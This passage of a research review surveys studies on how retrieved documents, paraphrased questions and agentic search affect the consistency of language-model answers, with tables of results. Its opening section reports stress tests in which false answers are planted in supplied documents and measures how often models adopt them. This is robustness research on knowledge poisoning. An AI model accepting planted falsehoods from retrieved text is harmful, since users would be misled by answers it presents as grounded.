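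| Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0 | 24.5 |
| Four agents trained by reinforcement learning to search | 48.0 | 37.6 |

Across the three datasets, the average gap between the instructions was 10.9 to 13.5 points. This gap shows that the instruction's meaning mattered, but it is not prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because the two instructions ask for different things. Paraphrasing an instruction is a fairer test. Exact wording had little effect on the average when the researchers tried two paraphrases of each instruction on two models. The gap changed by at most 1.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

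The position of the edited statement within its document also mattered. Under the strict instruction, the average adoption rate on TriviaQA was 37.0% with the statement at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. In a separate test that moved the whole document, the edited version had the most influence when it came last, even though the question came first, so closeness to the question cannot be the only factor.

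By design, these adoption rates include only questions on which the document could do harm. The separate test also measured how much accurate documents helped. With these documents, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B correctly answered 70% to 73% of the questions they had got wrong from memory. The strict instruction to defer to the documents did not detectably improve that result, but it raised adoption of the planted answer by 14.0 and 9.7 points.

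### Similar questions in place of documents

Supplied text does not have to contain evidence. In *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025) gave models other wordings of the question. They reasoned that a model that answers one wording but not another has the knowledge but fails to access it, and that seeing several wordings together might help.

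The study's main test of consistency used 5,518 groups of equivalent questions about people and things. The model answered five wordings from each group, first on their own and then with five other wordings added to the prompt. The study measured coherence, defined as the average similarity in meaning between the answers within a group, and counted correct answers.

| Model | Coherence, alone and with similar questions | Groups with some answers right and some wrong | Groups with all five right |
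|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.2, 81.2 | 868, 263 | 621, 1,059 |
| Llama2-70B | 81.4, 84.5 | 701, 690 | 607, 704 |
| Phi3-mini | 43.5, 61.7 | 337, 151 | 156, 234 |
| Smaug-72B | 54.5, 76.0 | 623, 360 | 566, 874 |

This is some of the best evidence for the 2023 argument, because the added questions contained no answers and few if any new facts. For Mixtral, the number of groups with mixed results fell by 70%. The number of groups with all five answers right increased, which would be hard to explain if coherence had risen only because answers became more alike in length or format. The effect was small for Llama2, which was already the most coherent.

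All five wordings had the same added questions, so this was a fixed-text design. The benefit might shrink if each wording retrieved its own set. Variety also seems to matter, since repeating the same question had no significant effect in the experiment by Shaier and colleagues.

In a more realistic test, a retriever found similar questions in a database of 38 million. Adding them to the prompt raised Mixtral's accuracy on factual questions by 4 to 8 points. In one comparison on 500 questions, accuracy was 73.5% with no added questions, 78.0% with questions that Mixtral wrote itself and 79.3% with retrieved ones. Retrieved questions also helped more than Wikipedia paragraphs did, and adding the questions' stored answers helped further. Lauriola and colleagues did not measure coherence with the paragraphs, so questions and paragraphs can be compared only on accuracy.

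The method can also lower accuracy. On another set of questions, Smaug-72B fell from 83.6% to 72.3% when it received equivalent questions. The researchers suspect its specialised training caused the drop.

### Sorting, filtering and training

Sorting the retrieved passages, the simplest remedy for sensitivity to their order, has done little for accuracy. Cuconasu and colleagues measured which positions each model used best and put the highest-ranked passages there. With five passages, this order was not significantly better than a random one for any of four models. They attribute this to strong distractors, which also rank highly and so end up in the best positions.

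Sorting the retrieved documents could still make answers more consistent. If two wordings of a question retrieve the same five documents in different orders, sorting them alphabetically would make that part of the prompt identical. Sorting would not help if the wordings retrieved different documents, and none of these studies tried it.

Filtering retrieved text has had mixed results. Cao and colleagues had models pick out the relevant documents before answering, but this did not improve robustness, perhaps because real search results contain distractors that are hard to recognise. *ReFilter* (2026) had more success with a learned filter that adjusts how much weight the model gives to individual tokens in the documents. Shuffling the passages reduced its accuracy only slightly, and by less than it reduced the accuracy of standard RAG.

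Cao and colleagues had more success with a different prompt, in which the model first answered from memory and then saw that draft alongside the documents. This consistently improved robustness, which fits the idea that text a model writes itself can make its answers more stable. But it also tended to limit the best accuracy the model could reach with retrieval, presumably because the model also stuck to mistakes in its draft.

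Training has produced the largest measured gains. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) trained models on deliberately distracting passages and got up to 7.5% higher accuracy than with conventional RAG training data. *OpenDecoder* (2026) reports better results from training with the documents in reverse order, and recommends shuffling them during training so the model does not rely on their position.

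*Stable-RAG* trains a model on the different answers it gives when the supplied documents are reordered. The researchers clustered the model's internal states, took one answer from each cluster, and built pairs of better and worse answers. If only some orders led to the right answer, the most common right answer was the better one. If every order failed and the documents lacked the answer, the better response was "I don't know". They then trained the model to prefer the better answer in each pair. The table compares how often shuffling still produced a wrong answer with this method, with the untrained model, and with Pos2Distill, an earlier method that teaches a model to use all positions equally well.

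| Position of the right document | Untrained (%) | Pos2Distill (%) | Stable-RAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.8 | 29.5 | 28.3 |
| Second | 71.4 | 55.8 | 54.7 |
| Third | 81.9 | 69.4 | 67.3 |
| Fourth | 85.5 | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| Fifth | 84.4 | 73.2 | 73.0 |

Despite the improvement, most of the problem remains when the right document comes late, and the gain barely exceeds Pos2Distill's. Part of the improvement may come from better answers in general, since a model that is wrong less often will score better on this measure even if order affects it just as much.

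Stable-RAG's clearer advantage is in accuracy, which rose from 45.7% to 52.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 48.1% to 50.3% for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three datasets and two retrievers. Similar training that ignored document order raised Llama's accuracy to 50.3%, so about 70% of its gain did not depend on the order-specific part of the training.

Training a model to use documents may also make it too likely to accept false information in them. The search-trained agents in *RAG-Stress* adopted planted answers most often under the soft instruction, which allowed them to use their own knowledge. These agents differ from the other systems in more than their training, so the comparison does not prove that search training caused the problem. Still, developers who train a model to ignore document order would be wise to check how it responds when a document is wrong.

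## Which models and conditions the experiments have not covered

The 2023 argument links the top-two margin to the number of answers that change when the wording does, but researchers have mostly measured only one or the other. The table lists the main comparisons. In the table, "both" means that one test used fixed documents and another used re-retrieved ones.

| Study | Models | Supplied text | Perturbation | Measure | Closed-book arm | Documents across wordings | Margins recorded |
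|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokaia and colleagues | T0_3B | Written by the model | Typos, synonyms, rephrasing | Judge's preference | Yes | New for each wording | First token, original wording |
| *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* | Mainly Atlas-base, 330 million | Retrieved | Sentence templates | Agreement between pairs | Yes | Both | No |
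| Perçin and colleagues | Three, 7 to 8 billion | Right documents or retrieved | Typos, tone, redundancy, ambiguity | Accuracy | Yes | Both | No |
| Cho and Watson | gpt-3.5-turbo, size undisclosed | The question's own passage | Paraphrases | Agreement, accuracy | Yes | Fixed | No |
| Shaier and colleagues | Five, including Llama-3.1 | The question's own document | Repeated question | Accuracy | Yes | Fixed | No |
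| Amirshahi and colleagues | Six, from Llama-3 8B to GPT-5 | One document | Leading questions | Judged accuracy | Yes | Fixed | No |
| Lauriola and colleagues | Four, up to 72 billion | Similar questions | Equivalent questions | Similarity of answers, accuracy | Yes | Fixed | No |
| *Out of Style* | Nine, 2 to 72 billion | Retrieved | Tone, readability, typos, translation | Relative drop in accuracy | Yes | Re-retrieved | No |
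| Ganesh and colleagues | Up to 16 open models | Retrieved | Paraphrases | Stable and unstable answers | Yes | Re-retrieved | No, but entropy and perplexity |
| *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B | Retrieved | Paraphrases | Judged agreement | No | Both | No |
| Yun and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.1 | Trial abstracts | Positive or negative question | Agreement | No | Fixed | No |
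| Yeh and Li | Three, up to 80 billion | Relevant or unhelpful documents | None | Answer likelihood | Yes | One wording only | No |
| Ozaki and colleagues | Nine, up to 72 billion | Helpful or unrelated documents | None | Entropy, accuracy | Yes | One wording only | Top option's probability |

### Margins and changed answers on the same questions

Few studies have both reworded questions and measured confidence with documents. Kokaia and colleagues did both, but they did not count changed answers. No study appears to have recorded both margins and changed answers on the same questions with no documents, fixed documents and re-retrieved documents. It is therefore unknown whether the answers that become more stable with documents are the same ones whose margins widen. Documents might instead work mainly by weakening the effect of the perturbation, as the results on typos suggest.

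Two studies included all three document conditions. The Atlas experiment comes closest to the missing study because it also counted disagreements between answers, but its model was tiny by current standards and only filled in blanks. Perçin and colleagues used larger models but measured only accuracy. Their fixed documents were also better than the retrieved ones, so the difference between those two conditions combines the effect of worse documents with the effect of changing documents.

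Recording margins would add little work with open models, which compute the probabilities anyway. Many commercial services return only text, so researchers would have to estimate confidence by asking the same question many times.

None of the studies in the table changed only the layout or punctuation of the prompt. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, however, padding the prompt with stray characters harmed Llama 3.1 8B more than typos did.

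### Rewording and newer models

Most of the models in the table came out before 2026 and have between 330 million and 72 billion parameters. GPT-5 is an exception, but Amirshahi and colleagues tested it on only 49 health questions.

There is more evidence on how newer models respond to rewording alone. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. They used a Llama model to make two altered versions of each question, one with synonyms and one with rearranged sentences. The table shows the average fall in score and how the fall from synonyms correlated with model size.

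| Benchmark | Fall with synonyms | Fall with rearranged sentences | Correlation of size with fall from synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice (accuracy) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.84 |
| SQuAD, answers from a passage (word overlap with the answer key) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | −0.47 |
| AMEGA, clinical cases (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | −0.67 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently steadier. But the MMLU correlation partly reflects starting scores. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, about chance with four options, and lost only 0.9 points, while Qwen3-235B started at 85.5% and lost 9.4 points. Relative drops differ much less among models that started well above chance, at 13% for Llama-3.1-8B and 11% for Qwen3-235B.

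Some of the synonyms also made the questions unclear. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, became "Anticipation-benefit". These changes might confuse even a student who knew both theories. The researchers told the rewriting model to keep specialist terms, but they don't report that a person checked its output, so the 7.7-point fall probably overstates the effect of true synonyms.

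GPT-5-mini's exact matches on SQuAD, where the model has a passage to read, fell by 5% in relative terms, compared with 12% for its accuracy on MMLU. The smaller fall on SQuAD would be expected from the 2023 argument, but the two benchmarks have different questions in different formats. The researchers also reworded the SQuAD passages, leaving only the answer unchanged, so the test did not keep the document fixed.

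Smaller checks on recent models found less sensitivity to rewording. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse stored memories about a user, compares 50 samples with paraphrased versions. The rate of one type of failure went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. For another type, GPT-5.2's failure rate stayed at 52%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased scenarios about what to attend to first.

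Those are overall rates, but *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) compares individual labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not, then relabelled them under three rewordings of its instructions. Between 11% and 16% of the labels changed. The sample had equal numbers of tasks at each level of exposure, so the rate for a typical mix of tasks may differ.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed. In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, prompting older models to reason step by step raised their sensitivity without improving accuracy much. Adding background knowledge written by a model lowered sensitivity and raised accuracy in most cases, which is close to what Kokaia and colleagues proposed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that newer models trained to reason are substantially more robust to paraphrase than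 earlier research would suggest. But that study tested moral judgements, which have no answer key, and gave the models no documents.

None of these newer experiments compares answers to the same questions with and without documents. It is still unknown whether supplied text makes a measurable difference to a 2026 model that already handles most paraphrases well.

### Assistants that write their own searches

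ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity can choose their own search queries, and their answers vary even when the question stays the same. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, repeating each of 200 prompts 50 times per assistant and country. The prompts were likely to produce lists. Two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time, so a test of rewording needs to use that rate as its baseline.

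Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also compared whole lists by rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. Pairs of ChatGPT's lists averaged 0.73. Pairs from answers that used the same search query and cited the same websites averaged 0.82, so those lists still differed. However, those answers may have drawn on different pages of the same websites, and the researchers could not see everything ChatGPT had read.

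Three studies compared rewording with repetition:

- Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend products, with rewordings such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (CRM is software for managing customers).
- Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, asked four assistants for cafés, restaurants and bars in Bali, using six phrasings for each kind of customer.
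- Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, made tiny edits to 200 Google queries, such as "what's" for "what is", and compared the sources returned.

| System | What the researchers compared | Overlap when repeated | Overlap when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Recommended brands | 0.50 to 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Perplexity | Recommended venues | 0.40 | 0.19 |
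| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Recommended venues | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Google AI Overviews | Ranked sources | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ranked sources | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary Google search | Ranked sources | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The studies use different measures, so results can only be safely compared within a row or a study. Rewording reduced overlap for most systems but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Pitenin found almost no gap for Claude Sonnet 5. Sensitivity to wording therefore seems to depend on the assistant, and a system's answers can vary quite a lot for reasons other than wording.

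Pitenin tested repetition and rewording on the same queries. Jack and colleagues measured repetition on 50 prompts and rewording on variants of about 20 others. Grossman and colleagues also used separate samples, so some of the gaps in these two studies may come from the choice of questions. Jack and colleagues' rewordings were also not always equivalent. For example, a model could reasonably answer "Compare top CRM tools" with a list but "which CRM should I use" with a single choice. They found that more reasoning effort did not help, but for reworded prompts they tried higher effort only on GPT-5.4-mini. Their study and Pitenin's both come from companies. Pitenin's employer, Norly, funded his work and discloses a commercial interest.

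Grossman and colleagues found that summaries tended to differ more when their sources differed more, with a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini. But they measured text similarity by shared words, so the facts may have changed less than the phrasing.

Assistants probably look less steady on recommendations than on factual questions because recommendations have many acceptable answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that overlap was about 0.2 higher for objective prompts than for subjective ones. No published study appears to have tested equivalent factual questions on these assistants against a baseline of repeated runs, or repeated such a test with search switched off.

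### Why searching could help or hurt

An assistant can correct a question before it searches. If someone types "when does the cannes film festival takr place", it may search for "Cannes Film Festival dates", just as it would if the question were spelled correctly, and retrieve the same pages. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that assistants turn wordy prompts into short queries, which they make more specific with each search. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) contrasts people's short and often mistyped queries with search agents' queries, which are usually well written. A second search can also find a page the first one missed.

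Two runs can also diverge at each search. In *RE-Searcher* (2025), adding, removing or replacing one word in a search query often changed the results sharply. If two runs had a 10% chance of diverging at each of five searches, they would follow the same path only 59% of the time.

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, measured how an early difference spreads. Their agent, built on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, repeatedly wrote search queries, summarised the results and reasoned about them. They ran it ten times on each of 20 questions, raising the temperature for one of these three activities at one step and using greedy decoding elsewhere. Averaged over the three activities, a temperature of 0.5 at the first step led to different answers in 51% of pairs of runs, compared with 37% at the second step and 32% at the third.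 This is good evidence that early changes affect answers most, as the 2023 argument assumed for tokens. A reworded question enters before the first step, so its effect might spread as far, but the study did not include reworded questions.

They also found a partial remedy, in which the agent proposed several sets of search queries, kept only the queries common to all the sets, and wrote its notes and reasoning in a fixed format. On 20 harder questions with a larger model, the share of pairs with different answers fell from 62% to 38%, while accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. Keeping only the shared queries might also help with rewording, since it should remove searches that arise only from a particular phrasing.

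Search results also change over time. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examines which pages of a website ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cite. Within a two-week window, 63% to 67% of the variation between pages was repeatable. Ten weeks later, only 14% was still shared for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and none for Perplexity. Recommendations may change more slowly than citations, because Pitenin found that answers two weeks apart were about as similar as answers on the same day. But a researcher who tested one wording in July and another in September could still mistake this drift for prompt sensitivity.

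### Research reports

Some assistants run many searches for one question and write a report of several thousand words. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. A typical report cited 79 web addresses, but the median Jaccard overlap between two reports' citations was just over 0.01. For the names they mentioned, such as organisations and products, the median overlap was 0.12. The reports may have agreed more than the citation overlap suggests, because different addresses can lead to similar evidence. But citation overlap was already so close to zero for identical prompts that rewording could hardly lower it, so a test of rewording would have to compare the reports' conclusions.

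No published study appears to have made that comparison. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tests research agents, including one based on GPT-5.4, on questions with details removed. A vaguer question may properly lead to a different report, so the test does not measure sensitivity to rewording that preserves meaning.

### Languages, long answers and unchecked paraphrases

Nearly all the comparisons of answers with and without documents used English. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* includes Spanish tests of open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, but these varied the phrasing of answer options and supplied no documents. *Out of Style* does not test dialect or idiom. Documents could help less in languages with fewer pages online, because a search that misses the best page has fewer other relevant pages to retrieve.

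Long answers have also received little attention. Perçin and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens, and most other studies asked for a name, an option or a verdict. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* covers longer explanations but does not compare them with answers produced without retrieved documents. It is therefore unknown whether retrieved documents make paragraph-length answers vary less when the prompt is reworded. Changes in early tokens should matter most in answers of this length.

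*When Protection Overrides Consequences* has a useful procedure for checking paraphrases. One language model rewrote 285 prompts under detailed instructions, and two others checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and actually changed the wording. They rejected 23 rewrites (8%). Some of those may have failed only on style, but if half had changed the question, keeping them could have raised the share of changed answers by up to four percentage points. The choice of rewriter also matters. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) warns that Claude Opus 4.7 may have had an advantage in the paper's paraphrase test because the model also wrote the paraphrases.
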